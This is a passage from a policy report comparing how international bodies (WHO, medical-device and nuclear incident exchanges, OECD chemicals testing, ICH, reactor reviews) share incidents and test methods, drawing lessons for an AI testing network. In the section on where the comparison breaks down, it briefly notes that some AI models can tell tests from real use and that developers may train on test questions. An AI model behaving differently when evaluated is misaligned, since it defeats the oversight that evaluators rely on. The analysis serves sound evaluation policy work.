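Partners that do their share now have better grounds to expect an invitation, and those that do nothing can lose their place for a stated reason. Both would be useful in an AI testing body. It should also not let the host government alone decide whether partners may attend a meeting, especially if the host changes every year.

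### What gave some outsiders more influence

Outsiders had the most influence when members could not reach their own goal without them. The Council of Europe's members wanted an American signature, the Arctic coastal states needed China's fishing fleet to stay away, and textile importers wanted China to accept quotas. Chinese research on Arctic ice is useful to the Arctic Council but less essential, because the Council's members can do much of it themselves. In AI, China's strongest source of such influence is probably its open-weight models, because the Network's members mostly depend on the developers to fix weaknesses in them.

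Entering early also helped. American officials took part in the Council of Europe's preparatory work from 2019, almost three years before there was a draft treaty. China, by contrast, began taking part in GATT when its basic rules were more than 30 years old, and in the Arctic Council 17 years after its founding. WAICO is new enough that a state joining as an observer in the next year or so might have some influence on what observers may do. A state that waits until 2030 will probably have to accept the rules already in place.

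Expertise seems to have mattered less than the survey of NGOs suggests. Civil society groups knew a great deal about AI and human rights, and they won better wording on impact assessments but lost on the treaty's scope. An Indian testing institute in the Network might similarly persuade members to correct how they count successful attacks, but have no say in which companies' models they test.

Status that members can easily withdraw is worst for outsiders with nothing else to rely on. China could miss the Honiara summit and still talk to Pacific governments through its embassies, and the United States could have walked out of the Strasbourg talks and remained important to everyone there. A small state or a single institute has no such alternative, so it has a greater need for a fixed term and written grounds for removal.

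The causes of influence can't be fully separated in these cases, because the outsiders that members needed were also the most powerful ones and would have had some influence whatever their status. The American experience over national security is the best sign that power alone is not enough. It also suggests that a testing body's members would resist opening their own security services' AI systems to inspection, even if a very useful partner asked them to.

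## How incident information has reached states outside the full membership

A state that mainly wants warnings needs little influence over an organization's decisions. It needs the warnings early enough to act on, with enough detail for its officials to check their own systems. Disease alerts, reports on faulty medical devices, reports from nuclear plants and calls for help from stranded submarines have all had to pass between members and nonmembers. In these cases, being on the right mailing list has usually mattered more than belonging to the parent organization.

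### Taiwan and the World Health Organization

China's government considers Taiwan part of China and opposes its separate membership in the World Health Organization (WHO). When SARS reached Taiwan in 2003, the island had neither an observer seat nor an official contact point at WHO. Taiwanese officials reported their first cases in mid-March. Specialists from the United States arrived within days, but WHO sent none until early May. By then the disease had spread through a Taipei hospital, and the authorities had sealed off the building with about a thousand people inside.

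Taiwan's officials could read WHO's public advice throughout, but they complained that they couldn't join its experts' discussions. It is hard to say how many infections earlier help would have prevented, since Canada and Singapore were full members and also had serious hospital outbreaks.

In 2005 WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations, their rules on reporting outbreaks. Each state now names an office that WHO can reach at any hour. That office must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO's staff examine the report and, if other countries need to know, post a notice on a restricted website for the other offices. In January 2009 WHO accepted a contact point in Taiwan's disease control agency and gave it access to the site.

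Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, as an observer from 2009 to 2016 but received no invitation in 2017, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare. By then Taiwan had a president whom Beijing distrusted. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that China's representative told the assembly that the "political foundation" for Taiwan's attendance no longer existed. Eleven countries argued that blocking Taiwan could slow the exchange of health information, but China's representative denied this.

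The contact point outlasted the seat, so Taiwan kept its official route for alerts. It might still have found WHO's technical meetings harder to get into. George Herald (2018) gives the Taiwanese government's count of applications up to 2017, and Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives a later count up to 2019. The difference between them covers the two full years after Taiwan lost the seat:

| Period | Technical meetings Taiwan applied for | Admitted | Share |
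|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2017 | 154 | 46 | 30% |
| 2018–2019 | 33 | 11 | 33% |
| Whole period | 187 | 57 | 30% |

If the ministry counted the same way both times, Taiwan got into about five meetings a year both with and without its seat at the assembly. This comparison is rough, because Taiwan may have applied for different kinds of meetings and the first row includes the last months of 2017, after it had lost the seat. But the figures don't suggest that having the seat made WHO more willing to admit Taiwan's specialists to other meetings.

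The two sides explain the refusals differently. In April 2018, China's Taiwan Affairs Office said Taiwanese experts were free to attend WHO conferences other than the assembly. George Herald reports that Taiwan's foreign ministry accused China the next day of having a "secret arrangement" with WHO that let Beijing veto Taiwan's attendance even at small technical briefings. Taipei Times (2020) quotes a Taiwanese official complaining that WHO mostly refused to explain its rejections. In 2020, WHO said that its member states decide membership and that its staff were working closely with Taiwanese experts on the coronavirus.

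In the best-known message through the contact point, Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO on 31 December 2019 about news reports of at least seven cases of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. The agency mentioned that the patients had been isolated and asked for any information WHO had. Taiwanese officials later argued that any health professional would have understood from the isolation that the disease might spread between people. WHO replied that the email didn't mention such spread. That is literally true, and the email reads more like a request for information than a warning.

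Taiwan had learned of the outbreak from online posts and news reports, and it began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan that same day. On 5 January, WHO posted its first notice on the restricted site and published a public report. Taiwan's access to the site therefore gave it little or no head start over the public in this case. Two Taiwanese specialists visited Wuhan in mid-January, but Taiwan had arranged the trip with the Chinese authorities.

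Losing the observer seat probably didn't reduce the flow of alerts, then, but the flow may always have been limited. Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledges the contact point but complains that in most cases WHO doesn't pass Taiwan's information on to other countries. It also objects to Taiwan being excluded from the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, through which WHO organizes rapid help during outbreaks. An AI contact point could have the same weakness. An Indian office reporting a faulty model to the Network would want a rule requiring somebody to reply and tell the other members.

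WHO accepted both Taiwan's contact point and its observer while relations between Taipei and Beijing were warm. When relations cooled, Taiwan lost the observer seat, which has a nameplate and appears in news photographs, but kept the contact point. Beijing seems to have found technical access easier to tolerate because few people noticed it.

### Reports on faulty medical devices

Medical-device regulators tell one another about dangerous products through an exchange that began in 1999 under the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a group of regulators and trade associations from Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Under GHTF (2009), regulators could join as full participants, who received every report, or as associates, who received only reports without confidential information. Some of this public information was still useful, because a recall notice on a foreign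 regulator's website may be hard to find.

Full participants had to be national regulators with their own working reporting systems. They had to train their staff, file reports and comment on other regulators' reports. An associate could be any public, non-profit organization that would use the information to protect public health. Associates had much lighter duties. They had to train the people who received reports and get the author's consent before sharing a report, but they did not have to file any.

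In 2012 the exchange had 29 participants, nine of them from outside the founding group, according to *Revision of the NCAR Exchange Program* (Demade, 2012). By 2013 it was sending out about 280 reports a year. *Review of the NCAR Exchange Program* (Demade, 2013) summarized a survey that every participant had answered. Participants wanted to keep the exchange but complained that reports came too late and mostly described corrections that manufacturers were already making.

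The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), GHTF's successor, replaced the old exchange in October 2015 to get earlier warnings and stricter confidentiality. IMDRF (2015) limited the new exchange to regulators on the forum's management committee. The new exchange had no associate grade, and regulators outside the committee were ineligible even if they had taken part before.

The number of reports fell sharply. *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Programme* (Hansson, 2017) counted only 29 valid reports in about two years. Most of the fall may be due to the new rules, which excluded many of the routine corrections that had filled the old exchange, so the 95% drop doesn't necessarily mean regulators became that much less willing to share. But the smaller group didn't produce many frank early warnings.

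Roche (2016), a European Commission official, writes in *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Programme* that regulators circulated 18 valid reports in the first year, and that 56% of them, or about ten, were confidential. An associate on the old terms would have received only the other eight. Regulators outside the European Union marked 80% of their reports confidential, so an associate would have learned very little from those in the United States, Canada or Japan.

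The current rules are in IMDRF's *Medical Devices* (2025). In one of their examples, several surgical patients develop infections and lose some of their sight, and an eye-rinsing solution is found to be contaminated. If Canada's regulator discovered this and thought the manufacturer had sold the same batch abroad, its staff would complete a form in English with the product, the batch numbers, what happened and how far the investigation had got. They could show the manufacturer a draft to catch technical errors, and they would then choose who would read the form.

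If the Canadian regulator marks the report non-confidential, a secretariat run by one of the participating regulators checks the reference number and attachments and emails it to everyone in the exchange, without editing the content. If the Canadian regulator marks it confidential, it sends the report itself, and only to regulators with which Canada has a confidentiality arrangement. Two regulators in the exchange that have no such arrangement therefore don't receive each other's confidential reports. First reports have no fixed deadline, but participants should answer questions by the date the author sets.

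A regulator that receives the report may use it to assess the risk at home, but it can't release the contents or call the manufacturer without Canada's permission. The 2009 rules were looser in one respect, because they let a full participant release confidential information in an urgent public health emergency and notify the author. An AI exchange would probably need a similar exception. If a fault in a British hospital's referral software might kill someone overnight, British officials shouldn't have to wait for an office in Washington to open before they can get permission to share the information.

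China and the United States both take part in the device exchange, along with 24 other countries and the European Commission. Russia is not listed as a participant, although Singapore's Health Sciences Authority names it as a management committee member in *International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF)*. A regulator with full membership is eligible for the exchange, but it still has to meet the conditions and find partners willing to sign confidentiality arrangements.

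The forum's partial members receive no reports through the exchange. IMDRF (2025) describes two main grades for individual regulators below the management committee. Official observers may attend closed meetings but not vote, and the forum expects them to contribute to at least half of its working groups. Affiliates attend open meetings and report each year on how they are implementing the forum's guidance. A report from Taiwan's National Development Council lists Argentina, Saudi Arabia and WHO as official observers, and India among the affiliates. A Saudi official may therefore attend the committee's discussions of the exchange but could still learn about the contaminated eye solution from a public recall notice.

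Taiwan has been an affiliate of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) since 2023, and China is a full member. IMDRF (2025) lists Taiwan's regulator under the name Chinese Taipei. China evidently doesn't object to Taiwan's participation in every technical body as strongly as it does at WHO. But affiliate status gives Taiwan only guidance and contacts, not early incident reports.

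Hansson proposed a web page for outsiders that links to members' recall notices. The page would be cheap and would save a small regulator some searching. It can't replace the exchange, because regulators use the exchange for problems that have not yet led to a recall. The committee seems in no hurry to widen access. IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2026) records decisions to admit a network of South-East Asian regulators to the forum and to consult the public on a framework for managing AI in medical devices, but no change to who may receive incident reports.

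The form already has a field for a device's software version. If regulators classed a hospital AI system as a medical device, they could use this exchange to warn one another about its faults without waiting for WAICO or the Network to create anything.

### Nuclear plants

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) set up a system for exchanging reports on safety problems at nuclear power plants in 1978. In 1983 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened it to all its member states with nuclear power programmes, and the two agencies have run it together since. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2020) lists some 35 participating countries, including several that are rivals: the United States, Russia, China, Iran, Ukraine, India and Pakistan.

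The original guidelines, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant*, let a country with no nuclear power plant join as an observer and receive the reports. In return, the country had to agree to start reporting if it ever had a reactor of its own. This promise required nothing of the observer until it began to run a reactor and could have accidents to report.

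This is the neatest solution in any of these systems to the problem of states that read reports without submitting any, but an AI body couldn't copy it exactly. A country without reactors can't have a reactor accident, but a country without AI developers may have thousands of hospitals and banks that run foreign models. Kenya could be the first to discover a fault in a model from California or Hangzhou. An AI body should therefore ask observers to report incidents involving the AI systems they use, and to take on further duties if one of their companies begins to develop frontier models.

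The nuclear system is thorough but slow. It covers incidents such as one in the 2020 digest, in which corrosion damaged the vent pipe of a fuel tank for an emergency diesel generator, which a plant needs to cool its reactor if it loses outside power. Under the original guidelines, a national coordinator collected the facts about an incident from the plant and sent a short report within a month. A detailed report normally followed within three months, with the type of reactor, the possible causes and the corrective action. The NEA's staff then had three working days to forward each report to the participants.

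Since 1995 the IAEA has managed the database and checked the reports' quality. According to the IAEA, each participating country names authorized users, who submit its reports and pass other countries' reports on to people in their own country. Under the original guidelines, a country's authorities could decide how widely to circulate an ordinary report for official purposes. A confidential report went only to organizations or people on a fixed list, and any wider distribution needed the reporting country's permission.

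States outside the reporting system have to wait for the published digest. NEA and IAEA did not publish their digest of 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 until 2020. They summarized six of the reports separately and turned the rest into general lessons about matters such as contractor training and ageing equipment. A new nuclear regulator would learn a good deal from these lessons, but an engineer could not use them to find out whether a particular valve might fail soon.

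The 246 reports average just over two a year per country. It is hard to tell from an average whether every government reports frankly. The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives the system mild legal backing by obliging its parties to take appropriate steps to share important experience with international bodies and with other operators and regulators. But each state decides what is important enough to send.

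Receiving a report doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. The NEA and IAEA found that events similar to earlier ones kept occurring, apparently because nuclear plants had not always carried out the corrections properly. If the same happened in AI, checking whether current recipients had updated their systems would do more good than sending reports to more recipients.

A separate convention, agreed after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, covers urgent warnings, which the reporting system was never meant to provide. The convention requires a government to notify others immediately of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. Nuclear officials can therefore send a short warning within hours and spend months working out why a pump failed. An AI body that used one form for both would probably get either late warnings or shallow explanations.

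The nuclear system also kept working after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it expelled neither country. The IAEA planned a meeting of the participating countries for October 2022, eight months after the invasion began and while Russian troops occupied Ukraine's largest nuclear plant (IAEA, 2022). Companies could attend the discussion of recent events, but only national coordinators and their deputies could join the analytical part. The plan doesn't show whether Russian and Ukrainian officials both came, or how candid they were if they did.

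Shared technology is probably one reason incident information has reached states outside the full membership. Ukraine, Finland, India and China all have Russian-designed reactors, so their engineers have a practical interest in faults that Russian operators find. Widely used open-weight models could give rival AI institutes a similar interest in each other's reports.

### Submarine rescue

The Russian submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000 with 118 men aboard. The Russian navy tried to reach it alone and accepted British and Norwegian help only four days later. Norwegian divers opened a hatch on 21 August and found the compartment flooded. Foreign help would probably have come too late even if Russia had asked at once, since the men who survived the explosions seem to have died within hours. But the delay persuaded navies on both sides that they should make arrangements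 before the next accident.

NATO and Russia signed a framework document on submarine rescue in February 2003. Around the same time, specialists from NATO and other navies set up a liaison office to track which countries had rescue equipment, where it was and how to move it. Russian crews took part in a large NATO rescue exercise off Italy in June 2005.

Two months later, the AS-28, a small Russian submarine carrying seven men, became tangled in nets and cables about 190 metres down off the Kamchatka peninsula. This time the Russian navy asked for help within about a day, and Britain, the United States and Japan responded. A British team cut the cables with an unmanned underwater vehicle it had flown in. All seven men came up alive on 7 August, about three days after the accident, with only hours of air left.

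We can't tell how much of this success was due to the 2003 agreement. The Russian government had strong reasons to avoid another Kursk disaster, and British officers could have offered help without an agreement. The exercises probably saved time by teaching each side what equipment the other had and whom to call, which is difficult to learn during an emergency.

The navies also shared very little information. Rescuers needed to know the submarine's position and depth, what was holding it, and how much air was left. They did not need to know what the crew had been doing there. For a larger submarine, they would also need the dimensions of the area around the escape hatch, so their vehicle could seal against it. A navy can give a rival this information without disclosing how quiet its engines are. An AI incident notice could likewise leave out the model's design.

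In 2019 a fire on a secret Russian navy vessel killed 14 sailors, and the Kremlin treated the details as a state secret. Earlier cooperation on rescue had not led to a habit of sharing investigations. An AI hotline could likewise help two governments stop a dangerous AI agent without either learning why it went wrong.

A Russian submarine, the Alrosa, joined a NATO rescue exercise off Spain in 2011. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO suspended all practical cooperation with it, including such exercises. The NATO-Russia Council, where ambassadors from both sides could talk about almost anything, still met occasionally until January 2022. The general forum outlasted the technical cooperation, though it could not provide submarine rescue.

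Some practical contact was still possible when another country asked for help. After the Argentine submarine San Juan disappeared in November 2017, American, British and Russian crews joined the search under Argentina's direction. None of their governments had to host a joint exercise or invite the others into an alliance.

### A seat or a place on the mailing list

The four arrangements gave outsiders quite different things, and charged them differently:

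| Arrangement | What the outsider received | Speed | What it owed | In a political crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO contact point in Taiwan | Notices on a restricted website | Five days in January 2020 | Reports on its own outbreaks | Survived the loss of the observer seat |
| Device exchange, until 2015 | For associates, reports without confidential details | No fixed deadline, and often late | Training, and no passing on | Closed to outsiders for other reasons |
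| Nuclear reporting system | For observers, the reports; for everyone else, a digest | One to three months; years for the digest | A promise to report once it had a reactor | Continued to include rivals |
| Submarine rescue | Equipment, crews and joint training | About three days in 2005 | The facts that rescuers needed | NATO ended joint exercises in 2014 |

There was a trade-off between speed and detail. The AS-28's rescuers worked from a few facts, while nuclear engineers could wait months for a proper analysis because most of the faults they reported had not caused an emergency. An AI system that works badly in one hospital may be running in many others, so a short notice should go out within about a day, even if nobody yet knows the cause. The full explanation can follow later, perhaps to fewer readers.

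A general observer seat did little to help states receive warnings. Taiwan had access to WHO's alerts before it joined the assembly as an observer, and kept it afterwards. Regulators that observe IMDRF's closed meetings are not part of its incident exchange. GHTF's associates, however, received some reports even though they had no say in running it. The nuclear observer clause was useful because it gave access to the reporting system itself.

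The seat still has some value. Taiwan's ministers could meet other ministers at the assembly and argue for better access, and an official observer at IMDRF can work towards joining the management committee, which would make it eligible for the exchange. But a state that joined either organization to get early warnings would have been disappointed.

Politics can also disrupt technical arrangements. NATO's members could easily stop the rescue exercises because NATO hosted them and a military exercise with Russia would have looked like forgiveness. The IAEA already included both sides, and its reporting system required no public gesture. An AI incident exchange would therefore be more secure under a body that rivals already belong to, or as a separate list with its own participants, than as guest access that the Network or WAICO could withdraw.

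Any such exchange would still have to deal with distrust between particular states. In the device exchange, a regulator can send a report to every participant or only to regulators with which it has confidentiality arrangements. This lets China and the United States take part without fully trusting each other. Regulators may mark nearly everything confidential, however, as those outside the European Union did in the first year. One remedy is to send every participant a short notice and protect the full file, as the IAEA protects intelligence.

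This suggests that India should ask the Network for a contact point before asking for a seat. A contact point needs a telephone, a few trained officials and an agreement on who must answer their calls. It would attract far less attention in Beijing and Washington than a seat would.

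## How rival states have shared safety testing methods

Through a contact point, India's officials could learn that a model had failed, but not how to test one. The contact point would also give other governments no reason to trust India's test results. Regulators of chemicals, medicines and nuclear reactors have worked on both problems for decades. In each field, a small group of mostly Western states began the work, and states outside the group later used the methods or helped to write them.

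### Chemicals

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to show regulators whether it causes cancer, poisons fish or lingers in the soil. If every country insisted on its own studies, the company would have to pay for the same experiments many times over, and these would kill many more rats. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) avoids this by requiring each member to accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed common test methods and rules of conduct.

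The regulator has to accept the data but can draw its own conclusions. If a German study finds that a pesticide damages rats' livers at a certain dose, another country's regulator can't demand that the study be repeated, but it can still ban the pesticide even if Germany allows it.

The common methods are the OECD's Test Guidelines, which number more than 160. One of them describes the Ames test, which checks whether a substance causes mutations. A laboratory takes bacteria that cannot make a nutrient they need, exposes them to the substance, and counts how many mutate back and start to grow. The guideline specifies details such as the strains of bacteria and the number of doses, so laboratories in India and Germany should get the same result.

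The rules of conduct are the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, was faking results, and regulators wanted to be able to reconstruct what had happened in a study. Under GLP, one named director is responsible for the whole study and approves a written plan before it starts. Staff sign and date their measurements, and if they correct a figure, the original must stay legible. People who took no part in the study check it, and the laboratory keeps the raw data and a sample of what it tested.

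Each government runs a monitoring programme, whose inspectors visit laboratories and audit their studies. Regulators abroad can't easily tell whether those inspectors are competent, so other countries evaluate the programme. The OECD's working group on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) sends three experts to examine it on site. According to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*, these evaluations recur for both OECD members and non-members.

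The OECD tells governments thinking of joining its Mutual Acceptance of Data system that a regulator does not have to accept a foreign study unless it meets three conditions. The laboratory must have followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, national inspectors must have visited it, and the inspectors' programme must have passed an OECD evaluation.

### How outsiders join the chemicals system

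*Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), by the Inspectorate of the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, describes a 1997 decision that gave states outside the OECD a formal way to join the agreement. A newcomer starts as a provisional adherent and must immediately accept studies from countries that have passed their evaluation, but those countries don't have to accept its studies yet.

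In the meantime, the OECD invites the newcomer's officials to working group meetings and training courses, and lets them watch the evaluations of other countries. Once the newcomer has built its own monitoring programme, three experts evaluate it. If the working group is satisfied with their report, the OECD's Council can invite the country to become a full adherent, with "the same rights and obligations as OECD countries".

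| Status | Must accept others' studies | Others must accept its studies |
|---|---|---|
| OECD member that has passed its evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| OECD member that has not passed | Yes | No |
| Full adherent from outside the OECD | Yes | Yes |
| Provisional adherent | Yes | No |

Seven countries outside the OECD are full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Thailand joined most recently, in September 2020. Argentina's status covers only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so other countries can still refuse its studies of medicines.

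OECD's undated list, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data*, shows that seven OECD members have not passed the evaluation: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg. American regulators must therefore accept a proper Indian study but may reject an Icelandic one, although only Iceland belongs to the OECD. The list also names an Indian official as chair and a French one as vice-chair, apparently of the working group that oversees the evaluations. India has got about as far as any partial member of the organizations considered so far, and it did so by passing an inspection.

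The OECD estimated in 2019 that mutual acceptance saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. An earlier estimate, in the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, put the net savings from its wider work on chemical safety at about €177 million, using data from 2006 to 2008. These are the organization's own figures, but chemical companies probably do save a lot of money and so want their governments to take part.

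### China's position

China has learned most of the OECD system's methods without joining it. Since 2005, inspectors from the United States, Germany and other countries have trained Chinese inspectors and laboratory staff, according to the trade news site AgroPages. Some Chinese inspectors also observed European inspectors' laboratory visits. JD Supra's *China in Talks to Join the OECD System* reported negotiations when the OECD had 34 members, so they took place between 2010 and 2016.

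Those talks have not led to membership. The lawyers Davies, Reineking and Westgate explain that China's 2017 pesticide rules accept chemistry and toxicology tests from foreign laboratories only if a mutual recognition agreement with China covers those laboratories. ChemLinked's *China Pesticide Registration* adds that tests closely tied to local conditions, such as those on residues and environmental effects, must take place in China. Neither China nor Russia appears on the OECD's list, which dates from 2021 or later.

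Chinese laboratories can download and follow the Test Guidelines even though China hasn't joined. Joining would mainly oblige China to accept foreign studies from the first day, before anyone had to accept Chinese ones. That may have put the government off, since Chinese laboratories would lose work that foreign companies now have to give them. If an AI body copied this arrangement, a rival could easily use the published method and decline the obligations.

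### Medicines

Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States began writing common technical guidelines for medicines in 1990. In October 2015, their forum became an association called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guidelines cover topics such as how long a drug keeps on the shelf and how to run a clinical trial. According to the European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*, the council expects its regulatory members to implement the guidelines they adopt. Unlike the chemicals system, the ICH does not oblige a regulator to accept a particular foreign study.

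A working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts each guideline. The group revises the text after a public consultation, then the regulatory members adopt it and each writes it into its own rules. As at ISO, an outsider can therefore influence a method most by having an expert in the working group.

Ordinary observers at the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) could at first attend meetings but not vote or appoint experts to working groups, according to *ICH Looks to Global Expansion*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, shortly before the council's June 2016 meeting. By contrast, the drug industry federation IFPMA, a standing observer, may appoint one expert and one alternate to each group, according to IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*.

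Other observers must also have some way to place experts in the groups, because the council expects applicants for membership to have appointed experts already. Slides from PAHO, the regional health agency for the Americas, set out the criteria. An applicant needs a record of regular attendance and work in the groups. For an industry association, regular attendance means at least three meetings in the previous two years. The criteria for regulators also include three existing guidelines, on stability testing, manufacturing active ingredients, and clinical trials.

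A medicines regulator has to do part of a member's job before it can join, whereas GATT in 1993 required governments that wanted to be observers to say that they intended to negotiate. Members can therefore see the regulator's experts at work and judge whether they are useful before admitting it. The Network could do the same with an Indian institute, for example by asking it to reproduce one published test and send a specialist to a technical group for two years.

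China's medicines regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in June 2017. RAPS's *ICH Advances Guidance, Adds New Members* reports that the regulator won a place on the management committee a year later, at a meeting in Kobe, Japan. At the same meeting, the ICH admitted Taiwan's regulator as a full member, a status Taiwan has no prospect of getting at the WHO.

Membership has changed China's rules for clinical trials. The council's latest guideline on trials, E6(R3), has applied in China since 31 March 2026, according to *China Profile Updated* by NIAID, an American government research institute that tracks trial rules. China also rewrote its national rules to fit the guideline, cutting them from 83 articles in the 2020 version to 54. *China on the Move*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the Chinese regulator deliberately left out operational detail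 because it applies the international text in full. A company running a trial in Shanghai now has to read both the national rules and the guideline.

The council wrote E6(R3) after China had joined, so Chinese experts had a chance to influence it, but it is hard to say how much they changed. There is much stronger evidence that China adopted a shared method than that it shaped one.

Russia's health regulator, Roszdravnadzor, has taken part only as an observer. India's drug regulator became an observer in June 2016 (Brennan, *ICH Adds 14 New Observers, Adopts New Guidelines at Lisbon Meeting*, 2016). By May 2025 the council had 23 members and 41 observers (NSF, *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) update*, 2025). Many regulators evidently think attending without a vote is worthwhile, although some may only want early notice of the rules their exporters will have to follow.

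An engineer who has to build an AI safety test would probably prefer the terms that the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA) gives its associate members to those the Arctic Council gives its observers. ICMRA's associate members receive every document the coalition produces and may join working groups, but they have no vote and attend plenary meetings only when the chair invites them (ICMRA, 2026). Arctic Council observers can usually attend meetings but have no general right to the papers.

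### Reactors

Regulators in several countries often review the same new reactor design at about the same time. The American and French regulators started the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme in 2006 so that they and others could share what they learned from these reviews. The NEA, the OECD's nuclear agency, provided the secretariat. China, Russia, India, Britain, Japan and several other countries joined, although China and India did not belong to the NEA.

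Regulators did the main work in groups for individual designs. American and Chinese regulators both belonged to the group on the AP1000, an American reactor that China was building. Russian regulators discussed Russia's VVER reactors with regulators from buyers such as Finland, India and Turkey. Americans and Russians met mostly in groups on subjects common to all designs, such as digital control systems, so they compared fewer reviews of the same reactor than their joint membership might suggest.

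Full members sat on the committee that set policy. Associates could join the group for a reactor design they were licensing, as the United Arab Emirates' regulator did for its South Korean reactors. This rule kept out regulators with only a general interest in the design. Every regulator in a group was doing its own review, so it usually had something to contribute.

Because a reactor's detailed drawings are trade secrets, the programme kept its working papers in a library that only participants could open, and regulators exchanged proprietary data mostly under separate confidentiality agreements. They published their conclusions as "common positions", which left out the secrets. The AP1000 group, for instance, wrote one on emergency valves opened by a small explosive charge. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the design groups also published positions on its lessons for their reactors.

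Common positions were not binding, and each regulator still made its own licensing decision. The programme's influence is therefore hard to measure, because a regulator might have asked the manufacturer the same question without first hearing it from a colleague.

The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme adopted a new framework in December 2021 and began work under it in January 2022. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA)'s *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme charts way forward* reports that the programme's new management board was willing to consider wider international cooperation. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 11 April, the OECD's governing body suspended Russia from the NEA, with effect from 11 May, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

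Full membership of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which Russia had held since 2013, did not protect it from suspension. After the suspension, the agency's programme could hardly run a group on Russian reactors normally. Finland soon had less need for such a group, because the company planning a Russian reactor there cancelled the contract in May 2022. Turkey and India still had Russian reactors under construction, and their regulators could deal with Moscow directly. Countries continued to exchange nuclear incident reports under the IAEA, which has many more members than the OECD's agency.

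### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The OECD can give away its chemical test guidelines because a pesticide stays the same whether or not its manufacturer has read them. The trade magazine StrategicRISK describes their free distribution as a contribution to chemical safety worldwide. AI test questions, however, lose their value once developers can train on them. Unlike pesticides, some AI models can also distinguish tests from real use.

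Chemical safety tests can stay useful for decades. Regulators still use the Ames test, which dates from the 1970s. When the OECD amended its collection in September 2019, it added two guidelines and updated six, together about one in twenty of the total. An AI test, by contrast, can lose its value within a year because every new model passes it. The OECD's Council approved amendments until 2018, when it delegated approval to a technical committee. An AI body would need to delegate approval from the start, and its specialists would need to be able to replace an outdated test within weeks.

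Publishing safety test results is less risky in chemistry than in AI. A report that a solvent damages the liver helps people avoid it, whereas some detailed AI test results would help an attacker.

A reassuring result is also harder to interpret in AI than in chemical testing. If a competent laboratory runs the Ames test and finds no mutations, a second laboratory will probably find none either. But if an institute reports that a model can't break into a network, another institute with better elicitation might find that it can. A duty to accept the first result would therefore be a mistake, and although the chemicals system exists largely to prevent duplicate tests, some duplication in AI is well worth the money.

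A finding that a model can do something dangerous is easier for another state to check than a finding that it can't. One recorded success is enough to show that the ability exists, and a foreign institute can try to reproduce it.

Governments and companies also have less to gain from mutual acceptance of test results in AI. Mutual acceptance saves chemical companies money because many countries' laws require the same studies. Few governments so far make a developer submit specific test results before it can sell a model, so there are few duplicate studies to avoid. Governments disagree about some of the harms, too. They all want to know whether a pesticide causes cancer, but Chinese and British regulators would want very different things from a test of how a chatbot answers political questions.

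### What would carry over

Much of the chemicals system concerns how to run a test honestly, and that part depends very little on what the test measures.

| Part of the chemicals system | Use in AI testing |
|---|---|
| Common test guidelines | Would work for procedures and scoring, but not for the questions themselves |
| Rules of laboratory practice | Would work with small changes |
| Mutual inspection | Would work if visitors stay away from secret questions and unreleased models |
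| Provisional adherence | Would work as a training period |
| Duty to accept data | Would work for proof that a model can do something, but not for proof that it can't |

Suppose an institute announces that a model broke into a test network in 3 of 50 attempts. Under rules like Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), its staff would have fixed the number of attempts in advance, logged all 50, including those that crashed, and recorded the exact version of the model. A chemical laboratory keeps a sample of the substance it tests, and an AI institute can keep a copy of an open-weight model. It can't keep a copy of a model that it reaches only through the developer's website, and the developer may change that model at any time.

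Mutual inspection seems the most useful part to copy. Three experts from, say, Singapore, Brazil and Kenya could visit a testing institute in Britain and another in China. They could watch the staff test a harmless public model on practice questions, read the test plan, and check that the log included the failures. They would learn whether each institute does careful work without seeing its secret questions or its best elicitation techniques. The idea is plausible because Chinese inspectors have already watched European inspectors at work in chemical laboratories.

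The visitors could still learn something sensitive, such as how the institute secures its computers. They also couldn't be sure that the staff work as carefully when nobody is watching. The chemicals system addresses this second problem by having inspectors audit completed studies. An AI institute could let visitors audit its older tests in the same way, once the questions had lost their value.

Institutes could share a test procedure while keeping their questions secret from each other. India and Britain might agree on the subject, difficulty and scoring of a test, and each write 200 questions that the other never sees. Both would then test the same model. If it answered 60% of the British questions correctly but only 35% of the Indian ones, the institutes would have reason to investigate, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points. The developer might have trained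 the model on leaked British questions, or the Indian questions might be harder. Repeating the test with a few older models would help show which explanation is right.

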